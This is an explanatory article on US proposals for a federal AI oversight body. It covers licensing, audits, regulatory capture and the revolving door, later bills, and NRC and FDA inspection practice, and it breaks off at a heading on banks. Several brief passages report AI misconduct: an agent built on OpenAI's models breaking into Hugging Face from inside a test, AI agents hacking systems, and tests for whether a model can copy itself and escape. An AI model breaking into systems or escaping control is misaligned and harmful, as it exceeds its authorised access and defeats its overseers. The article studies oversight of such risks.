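# An independent federal AI regulator: audits, conflicts of interest, regulatory capture and the revolving door

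## What is an independent AI oversight body, and where does the idea come from?

An independent AI oversight body is a proposed U.S. federal regulator that would decide which companies may develop the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, inspect those companies, and report on how the technology affects jobs and the economy. The proposal took its best-known form in September 2023, when Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a one-page Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. Congress has not created such a body, though several later bills would establish parts of one.

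Blumenthal then chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), they announced the framework on 8 September, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of the year. The framework has no legal force and lists what the senators want a future bill to do.

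### Basic terms

The debate over the agency relies on a handful of words from the study of regulation. A town's restaurants are enough to illustrate them.

- A regulator is a public body with legal power to set rules for a trade and enforce them. The town's health department is a regulator: it writes the hygiene code and can close a kitchen.
- A licence is official permission without which a person or company may not do something. A restaurant needs its food permit before it serves a meal, and the department can refuse to issue one.
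- An audit is a structured examination of a company's records, staff and systems against stated requirements, ending in a report. An inspector who checks the refrigerator log against the code, questions the cook and writes up the result has carried out a small audit.
- Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation, by the intent and action of the regulated industry, away from the public interest and towards its own. Suppose the largest restaurant chain persuades the department to demand equipment that only chains can afford, and the food gets no safer. The chain has captured the department.
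- The revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator and the companies it regulates, in either direction. The inspector who leaves for a job at the chain has gone through it, and so has the chain's former hygiene manager who now runs the department.

Registration requires a company to tell the government that it exists and what it makes, but the company can carry on without waiting for an answer. Licensing requires the company to wait for permission, which the government can refuse. After-the-fact enforcement requires no contact at the start. An official or an injured person acts once something has gone wrong, often in court. Car owners deal with all three, since they register the vehicle, need a licence to drive it, and may have to pay damages after a crash. The choice among these arrangements largely determines who has to prove what. A licence applicant must satisfy the regulator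 before going ahead, whereas in a lawsuit the injured person must usually prove the harm and its cause.

### The oversight clause, phrase by phrase

The framework that Senator Blumenthal's office published has five headings. The first covers the agency in five sentences, and the others cover legal liability, national security, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children.

Blumenthal and Hawley begin with the companies the agency would oversee. Developers of "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most advanced model behind ChatGPT, would have to register. So would developers of models for "high-risk situations", such as facial recognition. The danger of GPT-4 lies in what the model can do, whoever uses it, while the danger of facial recognition depends on the use, since unlocking a phone and picking a suspect out of a crowd may call for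 much the same software. The senators gave one example of each kind and no test for telling which other models belong.

They then turned to licensing. Licensing requirements would include registering information about models, but the page does not make clear whether every company that registers also needs a licence, or when a company would need one. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) described a rule under which only licence holders could work on models like GPT-4. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, testified about the framework on 12 September and compared the licence to a driving licence, which a company would need before making a model available. The timing matters because a company that needs a licence before training has to persuade the agency about a model that does not yet exist, whereas one that needs it before release can hand over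 the finished model for testing.

A licence would depend on the developer maintaining four programmes:

- risk management, a standing procedure for finding hazards and reducing them;
- pre-deployment testing, which means trying the model for harmful behaviour before customers get it;
- data governance, or control over the data that go into the model and how the company handles them;
- adverse incident reporting, which means telling the authorities when something goes wrong.

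All four conditions require a company to run programmes, not to achieve particular results. On a literal reading, a developer with a thorough testing programme would meet the testing condition even if its model did badly on the tests. A bill would presumably close that gap, but the senators did not say what score, or whose judgement, would lead the agency to refuse a licence, and they did not mention revoking one.

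The agency would have authority to audit "companies seeking licenses", but it is unclear whether it could also audit companies that already have one. WIRED reported that an independent third party would do the auditing, though the framework gives that power to the oversight body itself. At a hearing on 25 July, Blumenthal had spoken of testing and auditing by objective third parties or, preferably, by the new entity (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024).

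The same sentence calls for the agency to cooperate with other enforcers and raises the possibility of giving state attorneys general "concurrent enforcement authority", which would let them bring cases under the federal rules without waiting for the federal agency. Both senators had been attorneys general of their own states, and in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), the record of the September hearing, Blumenthal professed "a deep and abiding affection" for the office's powers. However, the framework only mentions "considering" this step.

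The agency would also monitor and report on technological developments and economic impacts, "such as effects on employment", but would have no power to act on its findings. At the September hearing, Blumenthal called massive unemployment his nightmare and conceded that the framework did not deal with it directly.

The senators end the paragraph by proposing that staff must follow "strong conflict of interest rules" to guard against capture and the revolving door. A conflict of interest is a financial or personal stake that could affect how an official does the job. This is the only place in the paragraph where the senators wrote "must" instead of "should". They did not say which jobs officials could not take after leaving, or for how long. They also did not say whether the rules would cover people arriving from AI companies, or shares that officials already own.

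The framework's larger gaps concern the institution itself. A later passage, on a public database of AI incidents, mentions "the new oversight body", so the senators evidently did not mean to hand the work to an existing regulator unchanged. But that phrase could describe either a new office inside an existing department or a free-standing commission. In July Blumenthal had said that the entity could be an administration or an office, and that its name mattered less than its enforcement power and resources. The framework does not specify who would appoint the body's heads, who could dismiss them, or where its money would come from. "Independent" is also ambiguous, since it can mean independent of the companies or independent of the President, and the staff rules address only independence from the companies.

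### Proposals before 2023

Legal scholars had been designing regulators of this kind for about a decade. Ryan Calo's *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014) proposed a body that would mainly gather expertise on robots and driverless vehicles and advise other agencies, courts and legislators, without needing to issue rules at first. Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Makers of certified systems would have limited liability, while makers of uncertified ones would be liable for harm even without proof of carelessness. Unlike a licence, certification would be optional for companies willing to accept the legal risk.

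Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) comes closest to what the senators later proposed. Tutt modeled his proposed agency on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may be sold. The agency would sort algorithms into classes, set standards for them, and require approval before the riskiest reached the market.

In 2022, Peter Welch, then a member of the House, introduced a bill to create a digital commission, and Senator Michael Bennet sponsored it in the Senate. Welch argued that year and the next that Congress cannot keep up with technology and should delegate the work, as it did when it created commissions for the railroads and Wall Street.

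### The 2023 hearings

The subcommittee's hearing of 16 May 2023 turned this specialist idea into a mainstream one. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the session, Senator John Kennedy asks each of them for specific reforms. Altman first proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also proposed safety standards that a model must meet before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. On testing, he went further than the September framework, which proposed testing programmes but did not require models to pass.

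Marcus also leaned towards a model like the FDA's. A developer would make a safety case, a reasoned argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would review it. He wanted the agency to keep monitoring products after release and have the power to recall them. Montgomery argued for regulating particular uses of AI through existing agencies. Senator Lindsey Graham, who had compared AI models to nuclear plants that need a permit to build, asked her whether there should be an AI agency, and she said she didn't think so. Later, under gentler questioning from Senator Cory Booker, she agreed that she could imagine the need for one. The law firm Pillsbury named Graham, Booker, Welch and Richard Durbin among the senators who backed the idea that day, and Graham was the only Republican of the four.

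Two exchanges showed how much was still undefined. Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme for something so vast, and noted that some rules, such as one for labelling AI-made images, need no licences. Altman agreed that the models of the day did not call for a licensing agency. He wanted one for the approach of artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly systems that can match people across most intellectual work. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked what a law should cover, Altman said the easiest threshold was the amount of computing power that goes into a model. He thought capability would be more accurate, and suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create novel biological agents. Four months later, Blumenthal and Hawley set a threshold below artificial general intelligence, at GPT-4.

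Hawley was sceptical, saying that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and preferred to let injured people sue. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. The framework ended up including both an agency and a private right of action, which lets individuals take companies to court. Its demand for strict staff rules may also be a concession to Hawley's doubt, though neither senator said so.

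Blumenthal worried more that a new agency would be weak than that it would be captured. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around 'em". In the same hearing, Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules. Altman said he loved his current job, and offered to send recommendations of qualified people. He was offering, apparently in good faith, to help pick the officials who would license his company, which shows where an agency's expertise might come from.

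### First reactions to the framework

Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) quotes Smith calling the framework "a strong and positive step". The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, also supported licensing in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), but asked for precise criteria for which models need a licence. It wanted the agency to revise these criteria over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. It also proposed a fast track for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as AI for autonomous transport. That is a narrower notion of risk than the senators', whose example of a high-risk use was facial recognition. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also thought that licensing would require agreed definitions of safety and harm. Its director had told a House committee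 in June that a new body to license AI software might be necessary.

Anna Lenhart, a doctoral researcher who had led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, told WIRED that she found the framework refreshing after years of expert testimony, but doubted that one body could have the technical and legal knowledge to oversee AI in cars, health care and housing. Smith's testimony partly addresses this concern. He would leave drug approval with the FDA, have every agency learn to assess AI in its own field, and reserve the new licence for frontier models and the riskiest applications. This makes the new agency's task more manageable, but someone would have to enforce the boundary between its responsibilities and those of existing agencies.

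Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, objected at the September hearing that audits, assessments and certifications are "half measures". He considered them necessary but argued that companies turn them into box-checking while their business models stay the same. He wanted outright bans on some practices, including emotion recognition, and duties of loyalty and care that companies could not bargain away. His criticism applies most to the four licence conditions, which a company could meet on paper.

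The May witnesses had already warned that licensing would favour established companies. Marcus described a regime that looks strict but changes little, with so much paperwork that "only the big players can do it". Altman gave the same warning and said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, leaving start-ups and open-source developers room to work. Blumenthal accepted that rules can help "the big guys to get bigger". The framework contains no exemption for small developers, though its focus on sophisticated models would spare many of them. In September, William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AI tools should be widely available rather than concentrated in a few powerful firms, and that no country or company controls a chokepoint in AI development. If he was right about the chokepoint, an American licence would bind American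 companies but not developers abroad.

Kennedy doubted that Congress was close to writing "a bill that looks like somebody designed it on purpose". He expected small steps, and recommended his own bill with Senator Brian Schatz, which would give consumers the right to know when they were reading something a machine had generated and who owned the machine.

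## Which federal AI bodies exist or have been proposed?

As of December 2026, no federal body has the powers that Blumenthal and Hawley described in 2023. The government tests some AI models when their makers agree, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several makers under its general powers. Members of Congress have proposed about a dozen ways to expand oversight, most of which would put it inside an existing department instead of a new agency.

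### Bodies that already exist

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the work closest to a regulator's, but it has no power over companies and evaluates models under agreements that developers can decline. It belongs to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards that companies mostly follow by choice. The Biden administration launched CAISI as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Congress never authorised it (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*), so a later secretary could presumably shrink or close it.

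President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, widened this kind of testing but kept it voluntary, and it rules out any mandatory licence or permit. Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access, before release, to models that pass classified thresholds for hacking ability. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes David Sacks, an investor and adviser to Trump, who called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases. Sacks also understood that the order would cover only models with a marked step up in hacking ability, not every new version. On that reading, most of a willing company's models would fall outside the scheme.

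In October 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. A president can use such a body to direct federal agencies. But Congress has not given it powers of its own, so it can demand from companies only what existing law lets those agencies demand.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and can order companies to produce documents and answer questions. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC could, for example, act against a developer that misled its customers about safety, but it has no authority to approve or refuse a model before release.

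New York will have a state oversight office under its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers must register with the office and disclose safety practices and incidents, but the office does not license models. Illinois goes further on inspection with S.B. 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

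### Compulsory testing in the Energy Department

Two years after their framework, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for any system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, including by publishing it for anyone to download, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

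A developer would comply by taking part in the tests, whatever the results. The department would send it a report on the risks, but as the bill stands the developer could release the model however alarming the report was. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing tests and does not make clear whether a developer must wait for them before release. Depending on how strictly the secretary read "participate", the department could hold up a release for months or not at all.

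The sponsors left the design of a permanent regulator for later. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend standards and licensing requirements to Congress, along with any changes a permanent system might need, such as a new office, a new agency or more money. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Secretary would also have to develop options, "including potential nationalization", for use if artificial superintelligence looked likely to arise.

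The Department of Energy is an unusual choice for approving products. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says the case for choosing it is that it runs some of the world's most capable supercomputers and has long experience of national security research. The article predicts that civil-liberties advocates and industry will question why an energy agency should do this work instead of an independent commission. It also cites Daniel Ho of Stanford, who wants testing before release combined with reports of harm afterwards, because tests cannot find every risk. The bill has no standing system for such reports.

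In September 2026 the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote. In their letter, they cited the summer's hacking by AI agents and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### An AI security office in the Commerce Department

The main rival is the *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds two tiers based on revenue and AI spending. A "large" frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

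A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. This is registration in the sense explained earlier, rather than a licence, because the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no ground for refusing it. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent a billion dollars.

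After registration, large developers would have to publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, pay for a yearly outside audit of whether they follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Very large developers would also need a private verifier licensed by the government. Most violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

The bill would control release mainly through emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or use inside the company after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, a provisional order would last 45 days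 and a final one 90, and renewing a final order would require a new finding. The developer could seek a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Unlike a licence, this would put the burden of proof on the government, which would have to make its case quickly with whatever evidence it had.

The FRONTIER Act's reach could narrow over time because officials could raise its computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. A developer who used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to build a model as capable as those the bill covers would be exempt until Congress changed the law. In 2023, the Center for AI Policy had asked for criteria that officials could revise as algorithms improved.

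A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary without Senate confirmation, would do most of the work. A critic on the forum LessWrong notes in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* that a single line in the definitions creates the post, although its holder must produce several sets of rules within 180 days. The critic has a point, since the bill covers the paperwork in much more detail than the office that would review it.

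Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would set up an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on. A week after the outline appeared, there was still no bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026).

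### Other proposals

Obernolte is also behind a much milder bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write CAISI's work into law for five years under a slightly different name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its June text would keep testing voluntary and deny the director "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". It would also bar every level of government from regulating an activity using information about it that a company gave the centre. A future licensing agency would therefore have to collect the same material again under its own powers. The House Science Committee advanced the bill on 25 June, Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

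The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would instead give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their largest systems, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and the breach began inside a test. It also covers only systems offered to others, and OpenAI had not released the model involved.

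On 9 October, Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, proposed a Cabinet-level White House office for AI oversight. According to MeriTalk's *Barrett Introduces Bill to Create Federal AI Oversight Office*, its Senate-confirmed head would advise the President, coordinate agencies and testify to Congress, and one of five deputies would be responsible for economic and workforce impacts.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a bill to create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release, compared with 30 days under the voluntary arrangement in Trump's order. Opponents blocked the bill on 29 September. His separate July framework includes a SAFE AI Act, under which NIST would lead a testing process. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a different measure with the same name.

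The proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Host and head | Power over release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Energy Department, under its Secretary | No release without taking part in testing | Introduced September 2025; sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Commerce Department, with an Under Secretary chosen by the Secretary; Trahan's revision has a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary | Secretary may suspend a model for 45 or 90 days | Introduced July 2026; revision in outline |
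| AI Security and Innovation Act (Obernolte) | NIST, with a director chosen by the Commerce Secretary | None | Through House Science Committee, June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Department of Homeland Security | Shutdown order after an incident | In committee since July 2026 |
| AI Safety Board bill (Warner) | A new board | Access 45 days before release | Blocked 29 September 2026 |
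| AI Governance and Emerging Threats Act (Barrett) | White House office with a Senate-confirmed head | None | Introduced October 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | A federal agency still to be created | Pause on advanced development until the agency exists | Introduced September 2026 |
| Cantwell's principles | NIST, as author of the standards | Independent audit before release | Six principles |
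| Bank-style charter | A chartering authority | Company would need a charter to operate | An idea under discussion |

An earlier U.S. Senate bill, S. 5616, introduced in the 2023–24 Congress, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power.

### What survives of the 2023 framework

Licensing has had the least success. None of these bills would immediately require AI developers to hold a licence. Hawley and Blumenthal now ask the Energy Secretary to recommend licensing requirements, and the FRONTIER Act would license the private verifiers but not the companies they check. A bank-style charter would revive licensing in a stronger form, because a bank cannot operate as a bank without one, and a regulator supervises the whole institution instead of approving single products.

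The FRONTIER Act keeps registration and auditing, though the developer would hire the auditor. The Energy Department bill would give the government direct access to models and records, which is closer to what the senators wanted in 2023, but it focuses more on testing systems than on inspecting how a company runs itself. The FRONTIER Act is more definite than the framework about the role of state attorneys general, who could opt in to receive incident reports and sue for penalties.

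The duty to report on employment is now scattered across proposals. Hawley and Blumenthal list a "significant erosion" of healthy labour markets among the incidents to test for, alongside loss of control and sabotage of infrastructure. This is an odd thing to test for, because nobody can measure a model's future effect on wages in a laboratory. Barrett would assign the subject to a deputy. The Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have had the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics add questions on AI to their surveys, but the July bill has no such section.

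Neither the Energy Department bill nor the FRONTIER Act has specific conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's own staff. The FRONTIER Act is strict about auditors and verifiers. For example, a developer could not hire an auditor in which it had a financial interest. But the Act's officials would be covered only by general federal ethics laws. The omission is surprising from Hawley and Blumenthal in particular, because they firmly demanded staff rules in 2023.

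### One agency, several or none

The case for a single agency is that one general-purpose model can write contracts, find software flaws and give medical advice, and no existing regulator covers all three. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, there was no obvious sector regulator to call. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan has proposed an independent AI safety agency, and a bill from Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar would halt advanced AI development until a federal agency exists. The halt would be a strong incentive to create the agency quickly, but it would also give opponents of AI development a reason to delay it.

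Supporters of relying on existing regulators answer that most harm occurs when AI is used, and that the officials who already oversee medicines or aircraft know those uses best. Christina Montgomery of IBM took this view in 2023, as did Brad Smith of Microsoft in part. The current bills follow neither plan. If Congress passed several of them, a developer could face testing by the Energy Department, a 72-hour incident-reporting deadline at the Commerce Department and a 15-day one at Homeland Security. The bills' powers to stop a model would also conflict, because the FRONTIER Act allows federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through an order from the Commerce Secretary.

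Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, favours safety standards without a licensing requirement. Her six principles, as listed by the National Law Review, include enforceable safety standards developed by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Under a standard, companies can go ahead without waiting for an official's approval, which avoids the queue that smaller developers fear, but they are punished if they fall short. This works only if NIST can write rules precise enough for a court to enforce, for a technology that changes every few months.

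The White House prefers self-regulation. Trump's June order attributes American leadership in AI to its industry's talent and a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and in September he and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on safety audits. He has also argued that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies and that China will not hold back its own companies. His administration also opposes many state rules. A December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July the FTC sought comment on a statement that state laws conflicting with a federal regulatory scheme must give way. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the FTC has no authority to override state laws, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can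 Erase State* (2026).

AI companies' own warnings weaken the case for self-regulation. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of AI going very badly at one in four. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are also harder to oversee. But supporters of regulation still have to answer the White House's argument about cost. A rule that delays a release by three months is expensive for a company, and no sponsor has yet shown how much the delay would improve safety.

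### What the next Congress can pass

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. They will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but most bills need 60 Senate votes to end a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives if every Democrat voted in favour. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto favours modest rules aimed at core concerns.

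Whether federal law should displace state law may prove harder to settle than the choice of agency. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, companies would accept federal duties, and in return states could not add new ones on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Republican backers value that limit on states highly. Erin Houchin of Indiana, a co-sponsor of the June draft, complained of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Trahan's revision would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one, and Lieu has said he would reject a federal ceiling. The revision may unite Democrats, but it removes much of what the bill offered Republicans, as Obernolte's hesitation suggests.

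Some incoming House chairs are lobbying against a select committee on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. Committee jurisdictions may also help explain why the bills choose such different host agencies, since the Science Committee took up the NIST bill and the kill-switch bill went to Homeland Security. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act and new language on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. But Mike Johnson, then the Speaker, signalled that the House would not act on AI before the election.

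The most likely law is a narrow one, perhaps giving CAISI a statutory basis, requiring incident reports and allowing some form of emergency order. Its sponsors might attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. A licensing agency looks unlikely before 2029 unless a serious accident changes Republican votes. Purser sees "real dealmaking potential", and an October survey found that 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, but Democrats disagree about licences and charters. Until they agree and find Republican partners, binding rules for frontier developers will come mainly from states such as California, New York and Illinois.

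## How do existing regulators inspect the companies they license?

In the United States, reactors, medicines and banks need government permission before they can operate or be sold. Their regulators have spent decades working out what to require of applicants and how to monitor them afterwards. The European Union's AI Office is new to enforcement and issues no licences, but it can already question and fine the companies that make general-purpose AI models.

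### Nuclear reactors

A company that wants to build a reactor sends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) an application that can run to thousands of pages. Much of it is a safety analysis, which describes the design and possible accidents and tries to show that the plant would withstand them. The company also submits plans for security, emergencies and quality control. NRC engineers check the analysis, send the company written questions and publish their own evaluation. An expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives a second opinion, and members of the public can contest the application at a hearing.

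Reviews have become much faster. According to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), a post defending recent changes at the NRC, two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia waited nearly four years for their licences, while the first BWRX-300, a small modular reactor, got its construction approval in 14 months. This comparison overstates the improvement, because Vogtle's licences covered both building and running the reactors, whereas the BWRX-300 will need another licence to run.

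The NRC is also changing its procedures. Contested hearings will start before NRC staff complete their own review and will have to finish within 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on the complexity of the case (The Vanguard USA, *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings*, 2026). A rule due to take effect in February 2027 would limit the expert panel to reviews that the law requires and to safety issues that are "novel or noteworthy" (The Vanguard USA, *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*, 2026). Applicants may now reuse test data from government reactor programmes, although the NRC says it will still judge safety for itself.

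Meanwhile, the NRC's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that most of the people it consulted were not worried about safety or delays, Freedom Bunker reports. GAO's *Nuclear Power* still called on the NRC to assess its workforce needs better. Nobody can yet tell whether the quicker reviews are as thorough, because a flaw that reviewers missed might appear only after years of operation.

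The NRC also stations its own inspectors at working plants. Each site has at least two, who have an office there, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector* page. Federal rules give these resident inspectors the same freedom to move around the site as regular employees, subject to security and safety checks. They watch maintenance, visit the control room and follow up on faults the company has logged.

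The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) covers factories that handle highly enriched uranium. Resident inspectors there are generalists, and specialists from regional offices carry out in-depth checks on subjects such as radiation or physical security. A resident inspector should spend at least 50 hours a year on site late at night, at weekends or on holidays, at times the company can't predict. A site with a single inspector can go up to ten working days without cover, a limit that was six days until June 2025.

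Living near a plant and dealing with the same managers every day can make an inspector too trusting. The NRC (2022) discourages resident inspectors from social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with those employees. Inspectors at the uranium factories must also spend at least a week each year at another site. The main safeguard is a limit on how long an inspector may stay at one site, which the NRC's commissioners raised from seven years to ten in September 2025. Their *Staff Requirements* (2025) memorandum explained that the posts had been hard to fill and told staff to accept applicants from a wider range of backgrounds. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson’s Comments on SECY-25-0042*, called resident inspectors the "eyes and ears" of the NRC and voted for the change.

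A longer stay at a nuclear plant gives a resident inspector more time to learn how it works, but also more time to get comfortable with its managers. The NRC (1997) weighed these effects at a time when its resident inspectors were less experienced than before and more of them were leaving each year. When the NRC (2026) graded its reactor oversight for 2025 on 17 measures, it rated itself red on completing basic inspections, issuing inspection reports and keeping resident inspectors objective through varied experience.

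The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows how much inspectors on site can miss. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid, which had left deposits on the lid of the reactor vessel for years, had eaten a hole through more than six inches of the lid's steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed to hold the pressure, kept the cooling water in. NRC staff had suspected cracks in lids of this type and had wanted the plant to shut for inspection by the end of 2001, but they let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the cost to the company had influenced the delay.

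### Medicines

A drug maker applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before first testing a new compound in people, and again before selling the drug. The second application contains the results of the clinical trials, usually including individual patients' records, along with the proposed label and a description of how the company will make the drug. FDA doctors, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists review it. The statisticians can rerun the calculations from the patient records, so they don't have to trust the company's summary. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six. For a drug with a new active ingredient, that period starts after a 60-day check that the application is complete.

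Before approving a drug, the FDA may also send inspectors to trial sites and factories. At a trial site, they compare hospital records with the data in the application, and check that the patients existed, met the entry criteria and gave consent. At a factory, they check whether the company can make the drug consistently and whether it follows the process described in its application. A company that refuses an inspection risks having its products treated as illegal to sell. If the inspectors find problems, they leave a written list, and the FDA can withhold approval until the company fixes them.

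A trial of a few thousand patients can easily miss a side effect that harms one person in 20,000, so the FDA continues to collect evidence after a drug reaches the market. Companies must report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days, and doctors and patients can also report them. The FDA also searches insurance and medical records for patterns, can order new studies, and returns to inspect factories. A company needs approval to make a major change to its manufacturing.

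In early 2008, American patients began having severe reactions to heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines. The FDA traced the problem to a contaminant in ingredients from China, and received reports of about 80 deaths that might have been connected. The agency had never inspected the plant in Changzhou that supplied the ingredient to the main American seller. Officials admitted they had confused it with a similarly named plant that the agency had already inspected. An inspection might have exposed the plant's weak control over its suppliers, but it might well have missed the contaminant, which resembled heparin closely enough to pass the standard tests of the time.

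### Banks

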